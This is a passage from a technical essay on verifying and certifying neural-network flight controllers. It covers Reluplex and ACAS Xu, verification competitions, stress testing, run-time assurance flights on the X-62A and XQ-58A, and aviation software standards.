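1. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so a − b and b − a each lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each unit replaces negative values with zero, so each gives between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

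The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to show whether the constraint holds. It is calculated as if both units could reach 1 together, but one of them is always 0. Splitting into cases gives a tighter bound. If a ≥ b, the second unit gives 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, the first unit gives 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the constraint holds.

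Splitting the input range also works here. Halving the ranges of a and b gives four squares, and the interval upper bound on each square is at most 1. With five inputs, halving each range once gives 32 boxes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Splitting on units can take just as long, because each split doubles the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. A practical tool has to avoid most splits.

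### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their tool on neural networks made for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to a newer family of systems than the units aboard the two aircraft that collided over Überlingen. Its designers used optimisation to work out the best turn in each situation and stored the answers in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because of concern that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory for the table, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. The final 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

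Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible orders: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the order with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous order (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

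Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them passed, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of two failures per million encounters. For an aircraft that has one such encounter per 1,000 flight hours, that is two failures per billion hours, close to the usual target. Tests of dangerous encounters are therefore far more efficient than hours of level flight. Katz and colleagues still thought such tests insufficient for a network, because it accepts a continuous range of inputs and could fail at inputs between those tested.

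Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. It starts with trial values for all the quantities in the network and repairs those that violate the constraints, one at a time. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also tightens the bounds on the values as it runs. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

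The team checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
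| Intruder directly ahead, moving away at a lower speed: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Six other properties, each about one network | 6 | Proved for 4, refuted for 1, out of time on 1 |

The first row alone took more than four and a half days of computing. The 35 refutations in the second row showed acceptable behaviour, because the networks tend to repeat their previous order even when the intruder is far away. The property was therefore wrong, and tracing each property back to a hazard might have prevented the mistake. The other refutation exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

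Katz and colleagues qualify their use of "proved" because Reluplex rounds its numbers for speed. It keeps the rounding errors small but does not guarantee that they never affect an answer.

### What the tools handle now

In 2017, a network of 300 units was about ten times larger than anything earlier tools could handle. Tools have since passed that limit, and the ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test in an annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Tools get 116 seconds for each of 186 questions, some of which originally took days to answer or went unanswered.

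The competition is also growing. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 results cover 13 tools and 24 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (about 94 per cent). Like the other leading tools, it computes bounds on graphics processors and splits a problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

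The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to what a tool can prove. The largest network classifies photographs, and the questions about it concern small changes to particular pictures, sometimes to a single pixel. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. When researchers gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers, it ran out of time on 5 per cent of them, even though those classifiers had been trained in a way meant to make proofs easier.

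The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a newcomer with a late bug gave 955. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no listed errors, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Anyone who relied on such a tool to approve a flight controller would want more assurance than a clean competition record. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce a proof with each claim that a property holds, so that others can check the claim.

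Rounding also remains a difficulty because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results, and different computers can round differently. When an output is extremely close to a limit, the value in the proof and the value computed on the aircraft may fall on opposite sides of it.

### From the network to the flight

Each ACAS Xu property in the table concerns a single output from one network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft move between them. For example, suppose a drone is flying at a wall at 15 metres per second and can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared. A tool proves that its network commands full braking whenever the wall is less than 10 metres away. The proof is correct, but the drone needs 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking at 10 metres, it hits the wall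 at about 11 metres per second.

Closed-loop verification analyses the controller and the vehicle together over time. One approach starts from all the situations in which a flight may begin and computes where the vehicle could be after each step. Overestimates compound from one step to the next. If every step makes the range of possible positions 10 per cent too wide, the range is 117 times too wide after 50 steps, and almost any flight appears to risk a crash.

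Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' orders would keep aircraft apart. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) shows that it would not always do so. Its method, quantized state backreachability, works backward from collisions. The analyst divides the possible situations into small cells, starts from those in which the aircraft have collided, and repeatedly finds the cells that could have led there one step earlier, given the networks' orders. If the search runs out of earlier cells before reaching a situation in which an encounter could begin, no encounter leads to a collision. If it reaches such a situation, the analyst has a candidate for an unsafe flight and can replay it with exact values to rule out an error introduced by the cells.

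In part of one encounter in the paper, the intruder is almost directly behind the aircraft and catching up. The networks command a weak right turn for nine seconds and then a strong one. The aircraft turns at exactly the commanded rate and the intruder holds its course, so neither a slow response nor an unpredictable intruder is a factor. The distance still falls from about 4,200 feet to 1,800 in 11 seconds, and it falls faster towards the end. Proving all ten Reluplex properties would leave these 11 seconds unexamined, because for the networks involved the properties cover only intruders that are more than ten miles away or roughly ahead.

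The result shows that a list of sensible properties, even with each one proved, may not be enough to guarantee the constraint that the aircraft stay apart. It concerns a compressed version of an early prototype, and it does not show how often unsafe encounters would occur in real traffic or that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same flaw.

Engineers can sometimes work out which network property would be enough. The drone at the wall can always stop if its distance is at least v²/10, where v is its speed. Call the situations that meet this condition the safe set. A proof then needs two parts: that no situation in the safe set is a collision, and that from every situation in it the network's next command leaves the drone in the set. The drone can then never leave it, however long it flies. The second part requires the network to brake at 22.5 metres when the speed is 15 metres per second,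 not at 10. (A real drone needs some extra distance, because it keeps moving between commands.)

For more complicated vehicles, researchers train a second network, called a certificate, to mark out the safe set. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes such certificates, with the controller and the equations of motion built into a single network so that an ordinary tool can check them. These problems involve between two and six quantities, such as position and speed, and networks of one to four thousand weights. In another set of problems, on the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions, a small network replaces the drone's equations of motion, so a proof applies to the real drone only as far as the network matches the drone's actual motion. Describing the motion of an aircraft in free flight takes at least 12 quantities, not counting those for wind, fuel or other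 traffic.

### When the input is a picture

The ACAS Xu networks receive distances, angles and speeds, so "intruder directly ahead" can be written as a few inequalities. A network that lands an aircraft by camera receives only the brightness of its pixels. Its constraint might be to wave off if there is a vehicle on the runway, but nobody can write that condition as inequalities over 150,000 brightness values, which is why the aircraft needs a trained network to recognise a vehicle.

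Researchers usually prove something narrower. They take one picture that the network classifies correctly and check whether it gives the same answer when every pixel may change slightly. The formula is exact, but it covers only slight changes to pictures that somebody already has. One image classifier in the 2026 competition classifies 84 per cent of its test pictures correctly. It provably still gets 66 per cent right when each pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. Another set of problems allows the camera to move, but one of its example movements is a hundredth of a millimetre. Such proofs do not cover rain on the lens or an unfamiliar runway, which would change the picture far more.

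A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the camera images. In one example from the competition, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Researchers joined it to an image generator that takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the angle of its nose, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, and a tool can check, for instance, that its output stays close to a simple steering formula throughout a range of positions.

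This recovers a statement about the aircraft's position, which is what an engineer wanted. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If it never produces a puddle that reflects the sky, the proof doesn't cover such puddles. Someone still has to judge, again without a formula, whether the generator's pictures resemble what the camera will see.

Engineers can also divide the task between proof and testing. They could prove that the steering is safe as long as the vision network's estimate of position is wrong by no more than one metre, and then measure on real pictures how often the error is larger. The proof is exact but holds only within that limit, and the arithmetic of failure-free tests still applies to the measured error rate. To claim fewer than one large error in a million pictures, they would need three million independent pictures without one. Consecutive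 frames from one video look almost alike, so they would add very little evidence.

### Searching for likely failures

When a proof is not feasible, engineers can still make their tests more efficient. If a controller crashes once in a million simulated flights, random testing needs about a million flights to find one crash, and many more to show what the crashes have in common. Adaptive stress testing uses a second program to search for failures. This program chooses the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It receives a large reward when the controller fails and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less probable ones. Over many attempts, it learns to produce failures that could plausibly happen.

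Suppose gusts follow a bell curve, so the penalty for a gust of s standard deviations is s²/2. The search finds that a drone hits a tree after a single gust of 4 standard deviations, with a penalty of 4²/2 = 8. It then finds that three successive gusts of 2 standard deviations also cause a crash, with a penalty of 3 × 2²/2 = 6. The search selects the second sequence because it is about seven times (e²) as likely as one strong gust followed by two calm moments. Tests in steady wind, like those on the delivery drone, would have found neither sequence.

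The method does not require looking inside the network, and it largely avoids having to define a runway in pixels. The runway's position is already set in the simulator, so engineers only have to define the failure, for example a touchdown more than ten metres from the centre line. The simulated images must still be realistic, since a network might fail on an artificial-looking runway but work on a real one, or the reverse.

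Mykel Kochenderfer, whose early work led to the ACAS X family and who co-wrote *Reluplex*, makes the general case for guided search in Stanford's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments*. He says that brute-force simulation takes a lot of computation and that AI models can help direct it. He also warns that an unrealistic simulator can lead engineers to greatly underestimate or overestimate safety, and that there is no hard guarantee that the model has caught everything.

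A search that finds no failures does not prove there are none, because the program may not have tried the conditions that cause them. Like the grid search on the delivery drone, it also covers only the disturbances its designers gave it. When the search finds failures, engineers cannot estimate the failure rate just by counting them. If it produces strong gusts 100 times as often as they occur in nature, a crash caused by one such gust should count as a hundredth of a crash.

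## Flight tests of neural-network controllers with run-time protection

Engineers can limit what a neural network does in flight even if they can't prove it safe or test it for long enough. Run-time assurance puts a separate, simpler mechanism between the network and the aircraft. This mechanism passes on, alters or replaces each command from the network. Engineers then concentrate on verifying the mechanism, and developers can retrain the network without repeating that work. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until someone can prove the properties of neural networks directly.

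### When to intervene, and by how much

Suppose an uncrewed wingman is approaching its leader from behind, closing at 20 metres per second. It can slow its approach by at most 4 metres per second squared, and it must stay at least 150 metres away. Stopping the approach takes 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres, so the protection mechanism must act before the distance falls below 200 metres. A half-second delay adds 10 metres, raising that threshold to 210. A mechanism that only compared the current distance with 150 metres would raise no alarm at 160, although the wingman could no longer slow down in time.

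The calculation assumes that the leader holds its speed. If the leader slows by 2 metres per second squared, the wingman's braking reduces the closing speed only half as fast. Bringing the closing speed to zero then takes 100 metres, and the mechanism has to act by 250 metres.

If the leader flies steadily, the remaining margin is h = d − 150 − v²/8, where d is the distance and v is the closing speed. The wingman is in the safe set as long as h is zero or greater, just as the drone was safe as long as it could stop before the wall.

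A switching mechanism leaves the network alone until the margin runs out, and then substitutes a prepared manoeuvre, here full braking. Some switching mechanisms are latched, which means they keep control until a stated condition is met. A filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft safe. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a computer repeatedly solves this problem:

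*Choose the command u that minimises ‖u_network − u‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0 for every margin h.*

The condition on h is a barrier constraint. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows, so the aircraft may approach a limit quickly when far from it but only slowly when near it. For example, if α(h) = 0.2h, the margin may shrink by no more than a fifth of its current value per second.

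At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the margin shrinks by 20 + 5a metres per second, where a is the wingman's acceleration towards the leader. The filter therefore requires 20 + 5a ≤ 0.2h. Suppose the network keeps proposing an acceleration of +1:

| Distance (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration the filter allows (m/s²) | Filter sends | Switch sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | +4 | +1 | +1 |
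| 300 | 100 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 250 | 50 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| 200 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

At 250 metres, −2 is the permitted command closest to +1. If the network had proposed −3, the filter would have passed it unchanged. The filter intervenes more gently than the switch but also earlier, and a badly chosen α could stop the wingman from doing its job.

### An override already in service

Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, is a switching mechanism that monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16s, partly because hard turns can disorient pilots or make them lose consciousness.

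An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height each second. If it takes one second to roll level and then pulls up at 5 g, it loses 100 metres in the roll and about 137 in the pull-up. The system has to act at roughly 237 metres above the ground, plus a margin for delays and errors in the terrain map.

A larger margin would protect more pilots but would also interrupt those flying low on purpose. The designers therefore made Auto GCAS wait until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues also cite a requirement that its recovery not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

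Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and it supervises pilots, who are usually trying to avoid a crash themselves. Its record is good evidence that a simple override can work on a fast aircraft. It is weaker evidence of how well the same override would contain a trained network, which might approach the limits far more often than a pilot, or in ways that no pilot would.

### The Have Leash analysis

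In 2022 Hobbs and colleagues published what they describe as the first STPA of a neural-network controller bounded by run-time assurance. They analysed a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed leader. To succeed, the network would have to bring the wingman to a commanded distance and angle behind the leader and hold it there for a minimum time. The researchers planned to train the network with proximal policy optimization, the same algorithm used to train the delivery drone.

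The wingman would be either the X-62A (a modified F-16) or a Learjet. Both can imitate the handling of other aircraft and have built-in limits that switch off an experiment and return control to a pilot. A safety pilot and a test engineer would be on board. The two aircraft would fly planned manoeuvres in daylight and good weather.

At the top level, the control structure contains the ground station, the leader, the wingman and other aircraft. Inside the wingman, the network sends its commands to a filter, and the filter sends commands to a selector, which passes either these or the pilot's to the aircraft. Three protections work in parallel:

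- The filter prevents collisions with the leader and keeps the wingman inside a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace.
- An envelope monitor watches quantities such as angle of attack and speed. It switches control to the pilot if one passes its limit or if the pilot asks.
- The safety pilot looks out for anything the other two might miss.

The team also wrote four "soft" constraints, which the network should learn to respect but the filter does not enforce. For example, when the wingman is within 500 feet of the leader, it should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail. It should also avoid the leader's wake of disturbed air. Crossing the wake quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can cause a loss of control.

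The appendix lists 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 requirements. Forty-two of the actions concern the information and warnings that the leader sends to the wingman, and most of these describe one item, such as airspeed or remaining fuel, as wrong or missing. The repetition produced mistakes in ten requirements, which say the leader must report a bad value, such as a faulty fuel reading, as "an invalid orientation rate". A team that followed them literally would send the wingman a misleading message. Hobbs and colleagues call the tables work in progress, and a review would probably catch these mistakes.

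Only four of the unsafe control actions concern the network's own output. One is sending a command that would cause a collision, take the aircraft out of the permitted airspace or harm the pilot. A possible cause, according to the analysis, is training without the safety constraints. An engineer could have identified all of this without STPA, including the remedy, which is to penalise violations in training, use the filter during training, or both.

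The entries about how the parts interact are more useful. The filter might send a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots, which would then treat a command of 500 feet per second (about 296 knots) as 500 knots. An engineer might switch the filter off and then on again when the wingman is already too close to the leader, and there may be no safe command at that point.

The analysis also exposed a gap in the procedure for changing the geofence during a flight. Someone has to check that the aircraft is far enough from the new boundary to avoid crossing it. After some debate, the team decided that the operator's interface should make this check before sending the new boundary to the filter.

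There appears to be no published report that Have Leash flew. One of its main aims was to test a filter on a full-scale aircraft for the first time. Singletary and colleagues believe their flights, in September 2024, were the first to use barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft, which suggests that Have Leash had not flown its filter by then.

Two of the Have Leash researchers later worked on a smaller demonstration of the same combination. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used uncrewed aircraft in place of spacecraft. Trained networks carried out an inspection task while run-time assurance enforced limits on position and velocity.

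### Trained agents on the X-62A

Neural networks had helped to fly crewed aircraft long before this. In a research programme that flew from 2006 to 2008, a network adjusted the aircraft's controls in flight, and researchers compared performance with and without it when control surfaces failed. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the project raised concerns about unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions. In 2009 NASA began a new project that put more weight on verification.

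In late 2022 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let trained neural networks, which these programmes usually call agents, fly the X-62A by themselves. The Air Current described the conditions as tightly constrained. By February 2023 an agent had flown the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). Even if nothing went wrong in 17 hours, the 3/n rule would exclude only failure rates above about one every six hours.

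Later in 2023, agents flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could independently disengage the agent but never needed to during the dogfights.

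That is encouraging, but a safety pilot cannot have been the main protection at the closest point. If 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second) was the closing speed, the aircraft would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in little more than a second. Boeing's engineers had assumed that a 737 pilot would need four seconds to start correcting a malfunction. A test pilot who expects trouble may react faster, but most of the safety must have come from how the team set up the encounter and from the gradual build-up.

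The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Frequent changes are sensible in a research programme, but they meant that later flights tested different software from earlier ones, so the flights are hard to combine as evidence of reliability. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-Piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) reports that the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the aircraft in May 2024. His flight shows how confident officials were, but a single flight adds almost no statistical evidence of reliability.

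### The XQ-58A

On 25 July 2023, trained agents flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a large uncrewed jet, on a three-hour flight in Florida that included flying in formation with a crewed F-15E, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2023). ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie* (2023) reports that the algorithms had already flown on the X-62A and been through millions of hours of simulation.

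With nobody on board, the test team could not rely on a safety pilot in the cockpit. The agent sent three kinds of command: roll rate, throttle and load factor, which is how hard the aircraft pulls, measured in g. Bowers and Thomas describe three layers of protection around it:

| Layer | Protection |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Limiters cut each command back to a fixed range, and an automatic trip disables the agent if speed or altitude passes a limit |
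| Agent | Simulation training teaches it to stay within the limits, and it disables itself if it passes one |
| Test procedures | The remote pilot can disable it at any time and must do so if it passes a limit, and the team rehearses what it might do wrong |

When the aircraft disabled the agent, other software brought the wings and nose level, steadied the speed and gave control to the remote pilot.

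Before the flight, the test team used STPA to examine this arrangement in three sessions of four, five and two days, including some training. They assumed the agent might do anything and asked whether the protections could handle it. They reported three main findings.

The command limiters could miss dangerous manoeuvres because they checked each command separately. An aircraft can usually bear less load while rolling than in a straight pull-up, so a roll rate and a load factor that are each acceptable alone can overstress the wing together. The limiters also didn't compare commands with earlier ones. With a roll limit of 90 degrees per second, they would pass successive commands of 10, −20, 40 and −80, although the aircraft would be rocking from side to side more and more violently. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres, not just large commands.

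Testing the automatic trip was also difficult because the team could not easily change its altitude and speed limits. If the trip has a minimum altitude of 5,000 feet, for example, testers would want to raise the limit temporarily to 15,000 feet, descend through that height and check that the agent switches off. With fixed limits, they would have to descend to 5,000 feet, where the aircraft would be in real danger if the trip failed. The recommended remedy was to make the limits adjustable and involve testers earlier in the design.

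The remote pilot could see when "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. A pilot who misjudges whether the agent is flying may leave the aircraft with no one in command or be surprised when the agent moves the controls. The crews of the 737 MAX also did not know what the software was doing, but in this case the analysts found the problem before the aircraft flew.

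By then the XQ-58A's design was fixed, so some of the remedies had to be extra test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call "heavy handed". This was partly because separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before anyone combined them. McCafferty and Bumgardner had the same difficulty with their model Airbus.

In DVIDS's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, an Air Force official is quoted as saying that the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". Bowers and Thomas more cautiously call the framework "effective but imperfect". Three hours of flight cannot show how the framework would handle the combinations and oscillations they had identified unless the agent happened to produce them, because a flight in which the agent behaves well tests the agent more than its protections.

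### A barrier filter on a fighter

Singletary and colleagues designed their flights to test the run-time protection itself. Between 9 and 20 September 2024 they flew the X-62A five times with software called Guardrails, which enforced limits on altitude, load and position. A human pilot took the place of the neural network and tried to break the limits.

Guardrails uses a prepared manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, to decide how much freedom the pilot can have. The software predicts where the aircraft would go if it began that turn immediately. It then calculates h, the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path. The command it sends is a blend:

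*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × command for the turn, where λ = e^(−βh)*

β is a positive number that sets how close to a limit the software begins to intervene. λ is almost 0 far from every limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the software has full control. If the pilot asks for 0.5 g near the lowest permitted altitude, the turn requires 1.5 g and λ is 0.8, then the aircraft receives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.3 g. The computer can work this out without solving an optimisation problem, which is hard to do quickly for a realistic aircraft, although the result is not the smallest possible change to the pilot's command.

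The aircraft completed all 14 test points. It stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits, and it flew along the geofence while the pilot tried to turn across it. Guardrails kept its load commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the aircraft responded with a lag that the model did not fully capture, and the measured load went outside the limits by fractions of a g. The claim that every test satisfied the constraints is therefore slightly too strong, though the excess was small and the team reports it openly.

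The flights also revealed side effects. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, λ rose and fell and the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. The team could have reduced this motion by taking more control away from the pilot but chose not to. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control speed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent such losses.

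In one test, two constraints came close to conflicting. Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it inside the geofence. Holding altitude at that bank angle takes 1 / cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, just below the 4 g limit. At 76 degrees it would take 4.1 g, so the aircraft would have had to exceed the limit or lose height.

The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the X-62A as a single point, with no wind and zero angle of attack. Singletary and colleagues point to theory and to experiments on drones and walking robots in which similar simplifications worked. The September flights support the simplification for one aircraft in calm, planned conditions.

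On full-size aircraft, these tests leave the two halves of the idea separate:

| Flights | Source of the commands | What could override them |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–23 | Trained agents | Built-in limits and safety pilots |
| XQ-58A, July 2023 | Trained agents | Limiters, automatic trips and a remote pilot |
| X-62A, September 2024 | Human pilot | Guardrails, with the pilot able to take over |

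A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a demanding substitute for a neural network, and Guardrails works the same way whether a pilot or a network sends the commands. But a network can reverse its commands many times a second, faster than any pilot can, and such reversals might expose lags that these tests did not.

### Hazards of the protection itself

A mechanism that can overrule the network is another controller, so analysts can look for its unsafe control actions too. Applied to the formation flight, the four types give examples such as these:

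| Type | Unsafe control action by the protection |
|---|---|
| Not given | The filter does not move the wingman out of the leader's wake, because no constraint mentions the wake |
| Given | The filter turns so hard to avoid the leader that it breaks a load limit, and the envelope monitor switches off both the filter and the network |
| Wrong time or order | The filter's calculation takes half a second too long, which costs 10 metres at a closing speed of 20 metres per second |
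| Wrong duration | A switch returns control as soon as the margin recovers, and the network heads straight back towards the leader |

Hobbs and colleagues anticipated most of this. They require the filter to work within the monitor's limits, and they ask how much margin to leave between the two. If the margin is too small, the pilot would have to take over at a bad moment, and if it is too large, the network would have hardly any room to fly. Rocket engineers face a similar choice with automatic flight termination, but a mistaken termination destroys the rocket, so the flight cannot resume.

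If the filter corrects every dangerous command during training in the simulator, the network may never learn to avoid the limits by itself, and switching the filter off in flight would then be more dangerous. Training without the filter could make the network stay farther from the limits, but gives it no practice at flying with a filter. The Have Leash plan included both kinds of network, so the flights could have shown how much the difference in training matters.

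Bad data is harder to deal with, because it can cause errors in the filter and the network together. In the Have Leash design, the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same position reports. If a report places the leader 100 metres further away than it is, the network may fly the aircraft too close, and the filter will calculate a comfortable margin and not intervene. MCAS had the same vulnerability to bad sensor data.

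Hobbs and colleagues rely here on the safety pilot, who can look out of the window and compare the view with the instruments. This works well for a daytime test with two aircraft, but it makes part of the protection depend on a person on board, and an operational uncrewed wingman would not have one. Its designers would need another independent way to measure the distance to the leader, and a rule for what the filter should do when the two measurements disagree.

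## What aviation and launch regulators accept as evidence

The X-62A and XQ-58A flew as military experiments in conditions that their test teams chose. A company that wants to sell an airliner must first convince a civil regulator that the design is safe, and the regulator decides what evidence to accept.

*A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) explains that in the European Union, only the regulations and their implementing rules bind a manufacturer. EASA's certification specifications and "acceptable means of compliance" rank below these and are not binding. Recommended practices from SAE International, a professional association, rank lower still. The American system is similar. A manufacturer may use a different method but must then persuade the regulator that it is good enough, so most follow the recommended practices.

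### Severity decides how much evidence

For large airliners, everything starts from the worst effect that a failure could have:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes and most people on board die | One in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few people die or suffer serious injury, or the crew can no longer cope reliably | One in ten million | B |
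| Major | The crew has much more to do, and some people may be hurt | One in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | The crew has slightly more to do | One in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Two SAE documents describe the work. ARP 4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP 4761A covers the safety assessment that accompanies it. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, who work at NASA's Ames Research Center, outline the sequence. For wheel brakes it would run like this:

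1. Experts carry out a functional hazard assessment, first for the whole aircraft and then for each system, and consider every phase of flight. One entry in the resulting table might be "all braking lost on landing".
2. In preliminary safety assessments, engineers check whether the proposed design could meet the resulting targets. They divide the targets among the parts and give each part an assurance level.
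3. In the final assessments, engineers use fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis and searches for common causes to show that the finished design meets the targets.

A mistake in the first step affects everything after it. If experts grade a failure too low, the manufacturer will test thoroughly against the wrong requirements, and the design will pass. Mbaye and colleagues also point out that ARP 4761A specifies which columns the table must have but gives little help in finding the functions to list.

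The probabilities apply to hardware. Pšenička, Fukalová and Lališ (2023) note in *Implementation of STPA methodology into military jet aircraft certification process* that engineers assign software an assurance level instead of estimating how often it will fail. Level A means that developers did a prescribed amount of checking. They have not shown that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, and testing could not show this. The approved process gives no probabilities for software, although critics often object to STPA for giving none.

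The level also depends on the design. If an accident requires two independent parts to go wrong, ARP 4754 lets the manufacturer develop one part to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. This looks promising for run-time assurance, with a neural network developed to the lower level and a simple monitor to the higher one. Thomas and Van Houdt report that one participant in the FAA's STPA evaluation thought a mostly level C system with level A monitors might be better than one built entirely to level A, if several kinds of specialist examined it thoroughly using STPA. That is one specialist's opinion, and a neural network would have trouble meeting even level C.

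### The chain from requirement to test

The trouble comes from DO-178C, the standard that manufacturers normally follow for airborne software. It has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. Most of them concern a chain of documents. For the landing software that waved off without considering its fuel, the chain would be:

1. The system requirement is that the controller must compare the remaining fuel with the fuel for another approach before it waves off for crosswind.
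2. A high-level software requirement turns this into behaviour: if fuel is below the threshold, do not command a waveoff for crosswind.
3. A low-level requirement gives the details, such as the units, how often to check, and what to do if the gauge sends nothing.
4. A programmer writes a few lines of code that do this.
5. Testers, working from the requirements, try fuel just above the threshold, just below it, and missing. They then check which parts of the code their tests have not reached.

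Reviewers check that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and they can pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves. If programmers add a requirement of their own, they must report it to the people doing the safety assessment, who may see a danger in it.

Now suppose a trained network makes the waveoff decision. Some links hold and others do not:

| Link | With a trained network |
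|---|---|
| System requirement to high-level requirement | Holds for fuel, but nobody can fully write down "a vehicle on the runway" for a camera |
| High-level to low-level requirement | Breaks, because training on data replaces the detailed design |
| Low-level requirement to code | Holds, if the finished weights count as the detailed design |
| Code back to requirement | Breaks, because no single weight serves a requirement of its own |
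| Requirement to test | Holds, but a pass says less about the inputs between the tests |
| Tests to code coverage | Easy to complete and almost uninformative |

In the third row's case, engineers could show to level A standards that the program running the network reproduces the weights exactly. Every document below the weights would then be in order, but the evidence would show only that the aircraft computes what the training produced. The fuel rule could still be missing from the weights, so the regulator would need some other reason to believe that they meet the high-level requirement.

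That reason has to come partly from the data. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, regulators must assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software. Manufacturers must also find the model's limits, including how it behaves in rare weather or with incomplete sensor readings, and show that those limits do not create an unacceptable risk. Retraining reopens the question because the new weights are in effect a new detailed design.

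### The standing of STPA

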